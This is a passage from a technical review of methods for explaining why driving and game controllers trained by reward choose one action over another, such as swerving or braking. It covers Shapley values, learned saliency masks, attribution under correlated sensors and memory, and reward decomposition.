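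Applying Shapley values to the policy explains the agent's choice but not whether the inputs helped it do well, so Beechey and colleagues call this use incomplete. Some earlier work had the more basic fault of averaging the actions themselves, although actions from a list have no meaningful average. For example, if a program numbers braking 0, carrying on 1 and swerving 2, the average of braking and swerving is 1, which stands for carrying on.

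Their framework is called SVERL (Shapley values for explaining reinforcement learning). *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) presents an extended version with three value functions. Each gives a different quantity for a state *s* when only the inputs in *C* are known.

**Behavior** is the probability of taking action *a*. The function averages the policy over all the states that match the known inputs, weighted by how often the controller visits them:

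$$\tilde{\pi}^a_s(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(S,a) \mid S_C = s_C\big]$$

If the only known input is that the next lane is free, the car's probability of swerving is its average across all situations with a free lane, most of which contain no obstacle.

**Outcome** is the return the controller would actually get if it had to act on partial knowledge:

$$\tilde{v}_s(C) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[G_t \mid S_t = s\big]$$

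Here μ is a modified policy that uses the behavior function above in state *s* and the original policy in every other state.

**Prediction** is an estimate of the return, made by the controller or an observer who knows only some of the inputs. The controller itself still sees everything and acts as usual:

$$\hat{v}_s(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{v}(S) \mid S_C = s_C\big]$$

Beechey and colleagues use the example of a car that follows road signs. The first sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, and the second points left and gives 2 miles. The car loses 1 point for each move and gains 10 for arriving. At the first junction, both directions lead to the destination by equally long routes. At the second, a wrong turn takes the car off the map.

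| What is explained | First junction: arrow / distance | Second junction: arrow / distance |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior (probability of the turn taken) | +0.25 / +0.25 | +0.25 / +0.25 |
| Outcome (return received) | 0 / 0 | +2.5 / +2.5 |
| Prediction (return expected by an observer) | −0.25 / −0.25 | +0.25 / +0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign makes the car turn right, contributes nothing to its success, and lowers its estimated return because the destination is still far off. Each is a correct answer to a different question. The behavior scores explain why the car swerved, and the outcome scores show whether it needed the radar to avoid a crash.

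In this example, the car follows only the arrow, yet the distance gets half the credit for its behavior, because the car meets only these two signs and knowing the distance is enough to work out which way the arrow points. The same effect could mislead an engineer if a car's radar and camera both measure the gap but its controller uses only the radar. The alternative is to fill in each unknown input independently of the known ones. That gives an unused input exactly zero credit, but it also tests the controller on combinations that never occur, such as a radar reading of 22 m and a camera estimate of 80 m. Beechey and colleagues prefer the first approach and say that users need to understand the assumption behind whichever they choose.

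The outcome scores understate how much inputs matter to fast controllers, because SVERL withholds information only while the controller is in the state being explained. At 20 steps a second, a car that braked for lack of information would get it back one step later and swerve, losing only about 0.07 points. The scores for the range and the free lane would add up to only that amount, even though the car would crash without them. A useful outcome score for a maneuver would require withholding the information for longer.

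Computing exact values is also slow, because it requires evaluating every combination of inputs and averaging over every state. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train one neural network to estimate the value function and another to output the Shapley values directly. In a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 53 states, small enough to compute the exact values, the average squared error fell below 0.01. Training also stabilized in versions with up to 36 inputs and at least 280 billion states, without needing many more updates as the game grew, but nobody can check the accuracy of the scores in games that large. Driving adds another problem, because speeds and distances vary continuously. Beechey and Şimşek say the main challenge in continuous state spaces is estimating how often a controller visits each state, since recorded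 experience covers these spaces only sparsely.

### VisionMask: learning which pixels to keep

Camera images have far too many pixels for computing exact Shapley values. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, instead train a network called VisionMask to produce saliency maps. It takes an image and outputs one mask for each action the controller could take, with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Pixels with values near 1 stay visible, and a plain background replaces those with values near 0. The controller stays fixed while VisionMask learns from the controller's responses to the masked images.

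Let *z*ᵢⱼ be the controller's score for action *j* when it sees the image through the mask for action *i*, and let *a* be the action it actually took. The contrastive part of the training minimizes, up to a constant factor,

$$-\log\frac{e^{z_{aa}}}{\sum_i e^{z_{ai}}} \;-\; \log\frac{e^{z_{aa}}}{\sum_i e^{z_{ia}}}$$

The first term is small when the controller gives swerving a higher probability than any other action with the swerve mask applied to its input. The second is small when the swerve mask leads to a higher probability of swerving than the masks for the other actions do. Two other terms keep the mask from including every pixel. One pushes the action probabilities toward being equal when the controller receives only the discarded pixels, and the other keeps the mask small.

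Zuo and colleagues tested it on Super Mario Bros, three Atari games, the shooting game VizDoom and the driving simulator Highway-env. The table shows how often the controller chose the same action from the masked image as from the full one. It also shows an "insertion" score, which is higher when the probability of the original action recovers quickly as pixels are restored, starting with the top-ranked ones. Explainer is an earlier method that also learns masks but was designed for image classifiers.

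| Method | Mario: same action | Mario: insertion | Highway: same action | Highway: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greydanus et al. | 16.9% | 20.2% | 92.7% | 24.7% |
| SARFA | 16.9% | 21.4% | 97.6% | 25.6% |
| Explainer | 92.2% | 49.0% | 95.0% | 24.4% |
| VisionMask | 95.9% | 67.6% | 98.1% | 25.8% |

VisionMask's gains are large in Mario but very small in the driving simulator, where SARFA does almost as well. Part of its lead over SARFA and the method of Greydanus et al. also comes from the choice of test, because VisionMask, like Explainer, trains on a goal very close to "same action from the masked image", whereas the other two methods only score how much each part of the image matters. The scores also depend on what replaces the hidden pixels. In Mario, using a blur instead of the plain background lowered VisionMask's insertion score from 67.5% to 56.9%.

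VisionMask contrasts the chosen action with all the others, so it doesn't fully explain why the controller chose that action over one particular alternative. In a scene where the car swerved, training discourages the brake mask from supporting a swerve but does not require it to make the controller brake. Comparing the swerve and brake masks therefore won't necessarily show why the controller swerved instead of braking.

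### Attribution on models trained on real traffic

A lane change may depend on another car's speed or on a gap in traffic, which are hard to explain in terms of pixels. In *Traffic Scene-Informed Attribution of Autonomous Driving Decisions*, Shi, Li and colleagues explain a model that takes 448 numbers describing the traffic and chooses between keeping its lane, moving left and moving right. The numbers summarize the positions, speeds, accelerations and gaps of up to eight vehicles, using statistics such as the minimum and average. The training data came from drone recordings of German highways.

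Their method adds up gradients along a path μ(t) from a starting point with the relevant information missing to the actual input:

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\mu(t))}{\partial \mu_i(t)}\,\frac{d\mu_i(t)}{dt}\,dt$$

The path starts at a nearby input, found by search, where the score for the chosen action has fallen to 0.3. With three actions, a score below a third means that another action has a higher score. The path is made of reconstructions of the scene as the network represents it internally, because the usual straight path can pass through unrealistic inputs where irrelevant features have large gradients.

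In one example, the model correctly predicted a move to the left. The inputs with the highest scores were the car's own speed, the speed of the car ahead in the left lane and the open road in front of it, the absence of vehicles beside and behind on the left, and the position of a car behind on the right. These are sensible reasons for changing lanes, but that alone doesn't show that the model's prediction depended on them.

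Shi and colleagues therefore also measured how well the scores matched the effect of removing inputs. The correlation was 0.685, compared with 0.642 for the best of six other methods and 0.608 for their own method with a straight path. For a second model, which uses camera images to choose whether to go forward, brake, turn left or turn right, the correlation was 0.822, compared with 0.779 for the best alternative. An explanation took 6.7 seconds for the lane-change model and 28.6 seconds for the camera model, so the method suits investigations after a drive.

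The lane-change model has no output for braking, so no attribution applied to it can explain why a car changed lanes instead of braking. The camera model has separate scores for braking and turning, so one could be subtracted from the other.

Many recent planners have no list of actions at all. They take images from several cameras and output a path. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, adapted perturbation to three such planners, called UniAD, GenAD and BridgeAD, using recorded drives. They divide the six camera images into small patches and look for a set *S* of patches that is both sufficient and necessary for the planned path ŷ:

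$$F(S) = -\lambda_1\,\lVert \hat{y}(S) - \hat{y}\rVert \;+\; \lambda_2\,\lVert \hat{y}(\text{all but } S) - \hat{y}\rVert$$

The first part gives a higher score to a set of patches if the planner reproduces the path from that set alone. The second gives a higher score if removing the set changes the path a lot. The search ranks large groups of neighboring patches first, then the patches within each group.

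This score counts any change of path, so a patch whose removal makes the car swerve too wide can score as high as one whose removal makes it brake. To explain why the car swerved instead of braking, one could instead measure how much closer the new path is to a braking path than to the original swerve. This is the same idea as subtracting one action's score from another's.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether three measures of how concentrated the attribution was in each map could predict which planned paths would hit something. The measures correctly ranked a colliding path against a collision-free one about 77% of the time, compared with 55% to 64% for the number and layout of objects in the scene. The maps therefore reflect something about the planner beyond how crowded the road is, although this doesn't confirm that the patches highlighted in any one map were the reason for that path.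 Producing one map took from 3 minutes for GenAD to 21 minutes for UniAD.

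## When do input attributions mislead?

A saliency map shows only that changing certain pixels changed the controller's output. If the map for a swerve is brightest over the empty lane, an engineer might conclude that the controller has learned to look for a way around obstacles. That explanation is the engineer's inference, and it may be wrong even if the map is accurate.

### Explanations read into the map

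*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) surveyed how researchers use saliency maps for controllers that learn from reward. Of 90 papers, 11 used the maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims. All 46 assumed that the agent was focusing on the bright areas, and 40 also offered an explanation of its behavior. Only 3 of the 46 had further evidence. Some claims were too vague to test, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy.

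To test claims like these, one has to change the scene and see what happens. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change. The examples in the table test the claim that the controller responds to an obstacle that has a free lane beside it.

| Intervention | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Only the pixels | Blurring part of the camera image |
| Semantics-preserving | The pixels and the actual scene, but not the concept in the claim | Replacing a white van with a red one of the same size |
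| "Fat-hand" | The concept as well, often by accident | Moving the van closer, so that it also hides part of the free lane |

Saliency methods mostly distort the input without changing the situation it shows. Atrey and colleagues instead changed the state of the game. They reasoned that if an agent has learned a concept, the saliency map should look much the same after any change that preserves the concept.

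Their first test examined the popular claim that agents playing Breakout learn to aim at "tunnels" through the bricks. In this game, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Saliency maps often highlight the area around a tunnel, which seems to support the claim. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient when it was on the left and more salient when it was on the right. Since the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, and the saliency still did not simply follow the tunnel.

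The second test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Perhaps the agent was using the score to tell where it was in the game. To test this, the researchers reset the displayed score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. Each change altered the agent's reward, usually because the agent died early, so the display did affect its play. Yet the score's saliency over time was almost the same as in the normal game. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was only 0.04 to 0.27.

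In a third test, also on Amidar, enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached the player. Over 1,000 frames, however, the correlations between distance and salience were weak, ranging from −0.30 to 0.12 for the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or farther away, the correlations were all within 0.07 of zero.

The Breakout result could also come from an agent that had mostly seen tunnels on one side, and so learned to aim at those and ignore the rest. The map would then be right about the original frame, and the mistake would be to generalize from it. The same caution applies to the car, which may have learned to swerve only to the left around obstacles.

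Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by intervention. A testable hypothesis names a concept, what the controller has learned about it, and the resulting behavior. One example is that the free lane is salient because the controller has learned to detect an open lane beside an obstacle and will swerve into one on either side. An engineer can check this in a simulator by moving the free lane to the other side. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated interventions would not work well on controllers with memory, because memory can carry the effects of one change into the next.

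### Scenes the controller has never met

Most methods measure an input's contribution by removing it. In a camera image, the removed pixels have to be replaced with something, and the result may be unlike anything in the controller's training data. The controller's response may then reflect the unfamiliar image more than the lost information.

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) notes that replacing inputs with average or zero values can add artificial signals, such as gray or black dots, while blurring removes fine detail but leaves the coarse pattern. The earlier example assumed that blurring the free lane would lower the score for swerving, but a blurred patch of empty road still looks like empty road.

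| What replaces the free lane | What the patch may look like | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| A blurred copy | Empty road | The car still swerves, so the lane seems irrelevant |
| Black pixels | A dark vehicle or a hole | The car brakes, so the lane seems important |
| A realistic truck | A blocked lane | The car brakes, so the lane seems important |

The black patch and the truck give the same answer, but only the truck tests whether the controller responds to a blocked lane.

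Huber and colleagues found a related problem when they tested five saliency methods on agents trained to play four Atari games. They replaced each network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time starting with the output layer, and redrew the maps. A faithful map should change considerably. But the blur-based maps of Greydanus et al. depended much less on the output layer than those from a similar method that covers patches of the image. The output layer turns what the network has extracted from the image into a score for each action, so a map that hardly depends on it is a poor guide to why swerving scored higher than braking.

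Researchers also have to choose settings such as the patch size. Huber and colleagues point out that people often adjust these by hand until the maps look reasonable, which favors plausible maps over faithful ones. They instead tried 4,918 combinations of settings and chose among them by insertion score, which Zuo and colleagues also used for VisionMask. Because this score depends on what covers the hidden pixels, Huber and colleagues calculated it with both black and random pixels.

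It is sensible to repeat the analysis with several replacements. *IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) does this for a robot arm, using an average image for its main results and flat gray, blur and random noise as checks. If the inputs rank the same under all four, the ranking is less likely to be caused by the choice of replacement. Giving missing inputs a special value does not solve the problem. Beechey and colleagues note that a controller cannot be expected to treat that value as "unknown" unless its training included it. If an engineer marks a missing radar reading as 0 m, the controller may respond as if the obstacle were touching the bumper.

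### Two sensors that show the same obstacle

Suppose a camera and a radar both detect the obstacle, and the controller swerves if either one does. Removing just one of them doesn't change the action, because the other still detects the obstacle. Testing one input at a time therefore gives both a score of zero, even though their detections caused the swerve.

Shapley values avoid this by also counting what each sensor adds when the other is missing. They give each sensor half the credit. But they do the same for a controller that swerves only if *both* sensors detect the obstacle, in which case losing either one would stop the swerve. The table compares the two. It also includes a controller that ignores the camera, and an *interaction* score, which measures how much the sensors contribute together beyond the sum of what each contributes alone:

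$$I = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{camera}) - v(\text{radar}) + v(\text{neither})$$

Here *v* is the probability of swerving, which is zero if neither sensor's reading is available.

| Controller | Stand-in for a missing reading | Single removal: camera / radar | Shapley: camera / radar | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either sensor is enough | Empty road | 0 / 0 | 0.5 / 0.5 | −1 |
| Needs both sensors | Empty road | 1 / 1 | 0.5 / 0.5 | +1 |
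| Uses only the radar | Empty road | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 |
| Uses only the radar | Inferred from the other sensor | 0 / 0 | 0.5 / 0.5 | −1 |

*InstaSHAP* (2025) notes that Shapley values generally split both kinds of interaction evenly among the inputs involved, so they don't distinguish between the two. The interaction score does distinguish a controller that needs both sensors from one that can manage with either. But it can't distinguish the controllers in the first and last rows, which have identical numbers even though one of them never uses its camera. That difference matters to an engineer deciding whether the car could cope with a broken radar.

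Statisticians have known for some time that correlation between inputs can make importance scores misleading. In *Feature Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) consider an outcome that depends on only one of *d* inputs, which are always equal to one another. Leaving out the input that matters doesn't make predictions less accurate, so its score is zero, while its Shapley value is only 1/*d* of its true importance. An input that the outcome doesn't depend on can also get a large Shapley value. They study importance across a whole dataset rather than in a single decision, but correlation causes the problem in both cases. They call correcting for correlation a "Faustian bargain" because it introduces other biases.

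Shapley values can give credit to inputs that don't directly affect the outcome. In one example from *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026), the first variable affects the second, the second affects the third, and only the third directly affects the outcome. The Shapley values are 0.33, 0.83 and 1.83, although the first two variables add nothing once the third is known. A Shapley value is an input's average contribution over all the orders in which inputs can be added. *MinShap* proposes using the smallest contribution instead, which gives 0, 0 and 1 and correctly identifies the third variable.

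This works if an input that adds nothing at one point continues to add nothing as more inputs become known. The earlier swerve example breaks that condition, because knowing that the next lane was free added nothing on its own but added 4 points once the controller also knew that the gap was short. The minimum would be zero, so the method would wrongly dismiss the free lane as redundant. It would also give zero to both sensors when either is enough, and an engineer who then removed both would leave the car without the information it needs.

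Retraining the controller can also change which inputs an attribution ranks highest. Two copies trained on the same drives may perform equally well while one relies on the camera and the other on the radar. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are collinear (they rise and fall together), no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof, verified with the proof checker Lean, assumes only that there are equally good models that use different inputs.

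Real sensors sometimes disagree, and engineers can use those disagreements to tell such controllers apart. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, examined about 400,000 objects in three driving datasets and recorded whether the camera, the LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) or both had detected each one. Traffic cones were nearly six times as likely as trucks to be detected only by the camera. Camera-only detections were most common at 10 to 30 m, a range that includes the obstacle 22 m ahead. Engineers can run the controller on real cases of disagreement to see which sensor it follows, so they don't need to invent a scene.

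Another option is to trace each sensor's contribution through the network. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) does this for networks that combine camera, radar and LiDAR data, separating the contributions at every layer. The method explains what the car detects, such as the van, but not how the detection led to a swerve.

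An input can also get a high score when it has nothing to do with the road. Suppose the radar reads the true gap to an obstacle plus an error caused by the car's tilt, and a tilt sensor measures that error. The controller can get the true gap by subtracting the tilt reading from the radar reading, so the tilt sensor matters as much as the radar, even though tilt is unrelated to the gap. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable, and *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists Shapley values, integrated gradients and several other popular methods that give these variables credit. The credit correctly reflects how the controller uses its inputs, but it doesn't mean that the car swerved because it was tilting.

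### Copying the last action

Many driving controllers learn by imitating recordings of human drivers. An action usually continues for many steps, so the previous action predicts the next one well. If the driver starts a new maneuver every 5 seconds and holds each command in between, a controller that issues 20 commands a second could copy its last command and be right 99% of the time. It would be wrong only when a maneuver begins, which is the moment a passenger asks about.

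de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a car whose camera can see the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on these images can learn to brake when the light is on. It matches the recordings well but fails on the road, because the light only comes on after the car has started braking. A network that can't see the dashboard has to learn to brake for pedestrians instead, and drives better.

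To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs of agents learning five simple control tasks and Atari games. These agents needed many more demonstrations to match agents without the extra input, or never matched them. In Pong, the extra input made the agent better at predicting the expert's recorded moves but worse at playing. The paper also cites a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, which compared networks with and without the car's past path as an input.

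| | With past path | Without past path |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recorded drives (perplexity) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

Attribution can expose or hide a controller's reliance on the brake light instead of the pedestrian. The two often appear together in the recordings, so a method that infers missing inputs from the others will attribute part of the decision to the pedestrian, and the map will wrongly suggest that the controller responds to pedestrians. A method that changes the light independently will correctly attribute the decision to the light alone, but it requires unusual images, such as a car braking for a pedestrian with its brake light off.

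The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose is to train one network on many versions of the task, each with a random set of inputs hidden:

$$\pi_G(X) = f\big([X \odot G,\; G]\big)$$

*X* is the list of inputs, and *G* has a 1 for each visible input and a 0 for each hidden one. The network also receives *G*, so it can learn what a missing input means. Versions with different inputs hidden are then tested in the environment, or compared with an expert's choices in situations where they disagree, and the best version is kept. This shows which inputs a good controller *should* use, but it doesn't explain why a controller already on the road swerved.

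Later work has narrowed the problem or simplified the remedy. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on controllers that copy their previous action, and trains them without access to the environment. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) find misleading inputs by varying each run's starting state, which requires no expert. They tested this on two simple systems, one that balances a pole and one that moves a jointed arm.

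The fault still occurs in current models. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes driving policies that use the speed reading to learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and robot models that largely ignore changes to their written instructions. Some researchers attribute such failures to the unfamiliar situations that a controller's own errors create, rather than to confusion about causes. Either way, the paper calls the problem a "standing hazard" because no fix for one case has been shown to work for another. In the robot controller it studies, copying an input reproduces part of the training target exactly, so more data would not remove the shortcut.

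### Causes that are no longer in view

A controller with memory can act on something its sensors no longer show. Suppose a bus blocks the camera's view of a stopped van just before the car swerves. The car may have swerved because it stored the van's position, but a saliency map of the current image can highlight only the bus and the road.

Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller*, tested how much a simulated walking robot relied on memory. Its network is recurrent, meaning that it carries 3,609 internal values *h* from one step to the next:

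$$h_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\odot h_t + \alpha\odot \text{ReLU}(h_tW + u_tB + b)$$

Here *u* is the new input, and *W*, *B* and *b* are learned weights. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The fraction α of each value that is updated per step ranges from 0.15 to 0.71. The slowest value therefore keeps about a fifth of its old content after 10 steps (0.2 seconds), even without feedback from the other values.

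The intact robot succeeded in 19 of 21 walks over various kinds of terrain. When the researchers reset the memory to zero before every step, it failed all 21 and stopped within 1.3 seconds each time. They also took 252 moments from the successful and failed walks and changed one thing at a time:

| Change for one step | Effect on the 15 outputs |
|---|---|
| Three different artificial depth images | None |
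| Memory of the depth-processing branch set to zero | None |
| Body measurements, commands and previous action set to zero | Median change of 1.5 in the most affected output |
| Motor memory set to zero | Median change of 2.4 in the most affected output, excluding first steps |

An attribution limited to the current measurements would therefore have missed the memory, which had the larger effect. The depth result shows only that the depth branch was inactive in this controller, because the robot received the same blank depth image throughout every walk. It does not show that walking robots can do without depth. Some of the memory's effect may come from putting the network in an unfamiliar state, since a memory full of zeros is normal only at the start of a walk.

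One can score the memory as another input, but saying that the car swerved because of its memory explains very little. The attribution has to go back through earlier frames to the one in which the van was visible.

An input from long before a decision can affect it even if the controller has no memory, because the controller's earlier actions shape the present situation. Suppose the car missed a 60 km/h sign a minute ago and so was going 72 km/h when it met the obstacle. At 60 km/h it could have stopped in 17.4 m and would not have needed to swerve. An attribution for the moment of the swerve can assign importance to the car's speed but not to the sign, which affected the decision only through that speed.

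To find such influences, one has to change the early input and let events run on. Kim and Park do this in simulation for a robot arm whose model takes camera images, joint positions and a written instruction. They divide a successful run into phases wherever the movement changes clearly, then treat each kind of input in each phase as a separate block. For a set of blocks *S*, they rerun the task from the start with the inputs in all other blocks replaced, and record how often it succeeds:

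$$V(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{success when only the blocks in } S \text{ are intact}\big]$$

The robot takes new observations throughout each rerun, so an early change can alter everything it sees later. Shapley values then divide the credit for success among the blocks. In 25 of 30 tasks, the most important kind of input changed from one phase to another. This method also identified the information needed for success more faithfully than one that measured only each change's effect on the next action.

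Kim and Park also calculate interaction scores for pairs of blocks from different phases. When two blocks could partly substitute for each other, replacing the earlier one made the later one about 3.3 times as valuable. The robot sometimes completed the task without returning to its original path, so a large change in movement need not mean that the lost input was essential.

For the swerve, one would measure whether the car swerved instead of "success", and rerun the last minute of the drive with the speed sign hidden or visible. This requires a simulator that can reproduce the traffic, as well as many runs. Kim and Park sample 128 orders of the blocks, so a task with 12 blocks takes over 1,500 runs.

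### What the scores cannot settle

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on any attribution method that shares *completeness* and *linearity* with Shapley values. Completeness means that the scores add up to the total change in output from a baseline. SHAP and integrated gradients (which adds up gradients along a path) both have these properties. The theorems also assume that the model belongs to a moderately rich class of functions, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

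An input can have the same attribution score in two controllers that respond to it differently. For example, two controllers receive only the distance to the obstacle. Both swerve at the actual distance of 22 m and brake at a baseline distance of 28 m, but one switches from swerving to braking at 22.5 m and the other at 27 m. In both, the probability of swerving rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual distance, so completeness requires a score of 1 for distance. Yet at 23 m the first controller would brake and the second would swerve.

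*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* shows that for any complete and linear method, there are models for which conclusions drawn from the scores are no better than random guesses. The scores may fail in this way on questions such as whether changing an input would change the decision, or whether the model relies on an irrelevant input. The paper shows that adding more inputs does not solve this problem.

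This is a worst-case result, so the scores may still be informative about a particular controller. It also does not rule out every method, since gradients are not complete in this sense and are still correct for very small changes. An engineer with a specific question can also skip the scores and run the controller on changed inputs. One run at 23 m is enough to distinguish the two controllers above. However, each run shows only the next command unless the engineer also simulates what follows.

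## What did the controller expect each action to bring about?

If a controller chooses by Q-value, it swerved because it expected a better return from swerving than from braking. This explains little, because Q-values of −4 for swerving and −13 for braking show which action the controller expected to be better, but not whether the difference came from the obstacle, the traffic or the time that braking would have lost.

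### One Q-value for each kind of reward

Designers usually build a reward by adding up several terms, and the controller receives only the total. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, keep the terms separate. The controller learns one Q-value for each type of reward *c* and still picks the action with the highest sum:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

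To compare the fact with the foil, one subtracts their Q-values type by type:

$$\Delta_c = Q_c(s,\text{swerve}) - Q_c(s,\text{brake})$$

Suppose the car's reward has four parts, and this time another car is coming up behind in the next lane. Each score below is for a whole maneuver.

| Reward type | Swerve | Brake | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | −1 | −9 | +8 |
| Adjacent-lane traffic | −4 | 0 | −4 |
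| Comfort | −2 | −3 | +1 |
| Progress | +3 | −1 | +4 |
| Total | −4 | −13 | +9 |

Swerving is worse for the traffic in the next lane and better in every other respect. A reward with a dozen types would give a much longer list, so Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it to a *minimal sufficient explanation*. They add up the disadvantages of the chosen action to get a total *d*, then find the smallest set of advantages that outweighs it:

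$$\text{MSX}^+ = \text{the smallest set } M \text{ such that } \sum_{c \in M} \Delta_c > d$$

Here *d* is 4. The collision difference of 8 exceeds *d* on its own, but the progress difference of 4 only equals it. The short answer is therefore that swerving reduced the expected collision penalty by more than it added in traffic penalties.

A second set, MSX⁻, lists the disadvantages that make all of those advantages necessary. It is the smallest set of disadvantages whose total exceeds

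$$v = \sum_{c \in \text{MSX}^+} \Delta_c \;-\; \min_{c \in \text{MSX}^+} \Delta_c$$

which is what remains of the advantages without the smallest one. Suppose the traffic difference were −10 instead of −4. Collision and progress together, at 12, would then be needed to outweigh it. Without progress only 8 would remain, so the traffic penalty is what makes both advantages necessary. In the original example *v* is zero, and MSX⁻ again contains the traffic penalty.

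Although the collision penalty is sufficient to explain the swerve, the car would have swerved without it, because swerving still wins by 1 point when the collision row is deleted from the table. *Strategy Masking* (2025) describes a way to run this test on a trained controller, by giving each component a weight and letting the controller choose by the weighted sum. The car still swerves when collision has a weight of zero, but it brakes when progress does too. The result applies only to this choice, because the remaining scores still assume that the car will follow its original policy afterwards.

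### Components that assume different futures

The components are useful only if they all describe the same future. An earlier method, the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), trains each one as if the controller would go on to do whatever is best for that component alone. The progress score for braking might then assume that the car speeds up again at once, while the collision score assumes that it stays stopped. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead find the next action *a*⁺ with the best total and use it for every component, moving each Q-value toward

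$$r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s', a^+), \qquad a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s',a')$$

They proved that this gives the correct component values if the controller stores them in a table. The proof does not cover neural networks.

In a small grid game, an HRA agent stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its component values showed that it expected to collect both the treasure and some gold elsewhere after walking into the wall, whereas taking the treasure immediately would end the game. But the treasure value was based on one route and the gold value on another. The agent could not follow both, and at the next step it faced the same choice again.

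The method also exposed faults in agents trained to land a spacecraft in the game Lunar Lander. Agents trained with consistent components landed safely, but near the landing pad their choices depended almost entirely on *shaping rewards*, the extra points that designers add to guide training, and hardly at all on the crash penalty. In the HRA agent, some components that could only receive penalties had large positive values, because small errors early in training had grown with later updates. The total Q-value would have hidden both problems. Engineers can make the same check on a car, whose collision score should never be above zero.

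### Consequences described in words

Even with a collision score of −9, a reader can't tell what event the controller expected. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found 16 works that explain an action by the future states expected to follow it, and 10 that explain it by the expected rewards.

When van der Waa and colleagues simulate the fact and the foil, they take the most likely next state at each step. Classifiers then translate the states and actions into named situations and outcomes, such as being next to a wall or falling into a trap, and a template turns these into sentences. For the car, the two lists might be:

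- **Swerve:** enters the next lane, makes the car behind slow down, passes the obstacle.
- **Brake:** stays in lane, hits the obstacle.

The basic contrastive explanation lists the outcomes the controller expected from swerving (the fact) but not from braking (the foil). This would leave out the collision, the main reason not to brake, because the controller expected it only from braking. Explaining the swerve therefore requires the fuller version, which lists every outcome expected from either action but not both.

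Following only the most likely path can also leave out other outcomes that have a substantial chance of happening, as Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*. If braking had a 40% chance of ending in a collision, the most likely path could still show the car stopping safely.

### A record kept during training

A simulation shows what happens in the simulator when the controller follows its policy, which may differ from what the controller learned to expect. Suppose a car was trained mostly on wet roads and so gives braking a low Q-value. A simulation on a dry road would show that the car could have braked in time, but not why it swerved.

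Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, record the expected future while the controller is still learning. For each state and action, their *belief map* **H** lists how often the controller should expect to reach every other state and action, with later visits discounted. Whenever training updates a Q-value, it updates the map by the same rule:

$$\mathbf{H}(s,a) \leftarrow \mathbf{H}(s,a) + \alpha\big[\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma\,\mathbf{H}(s',a^*) - \mathbf{H}(s,a)\big]$$

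Here α is the learning rate, **1** has a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else, and *a*\* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. Multiplying each entry of the map by the reward for that state and action and adding up the results gives the Q-value exactly. The map therefore shows the future that the Q-value was calculated from, even if that future is unrealistic. For example, Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of experience. It stopped drawing cards too early, and its map showed that it overestimated the chance of going bust.

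Nobody can recover this record from the Q-values afterwards. Yau and colleagues prove this with a game of two moves. Going up twice or down twice earns 2 points, while the other two routes earn 1. Both first moves have a Q-value of 2, and so does the starting position, so you can't tell from the starting position's value which route the agent expects to take. Similarly, a Q-value of −10 for the car could mean a 10% chance of a 100-point collision or a certain 10-point penalty.

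The proof shows that the values alone are not enough to recover what the controller expected to happen. An engineer could still train a new predictor on further drives, but it would learn what the policy leads to now, which may differ from what the controller learned to expect.

Subtracting the maps for two actions gives a contrastive explanation. In a game where a taxi collects and delivers a passenger, one comparison revealed two equally good routes. Another showed that the second-best action would leave the taxi stuck.

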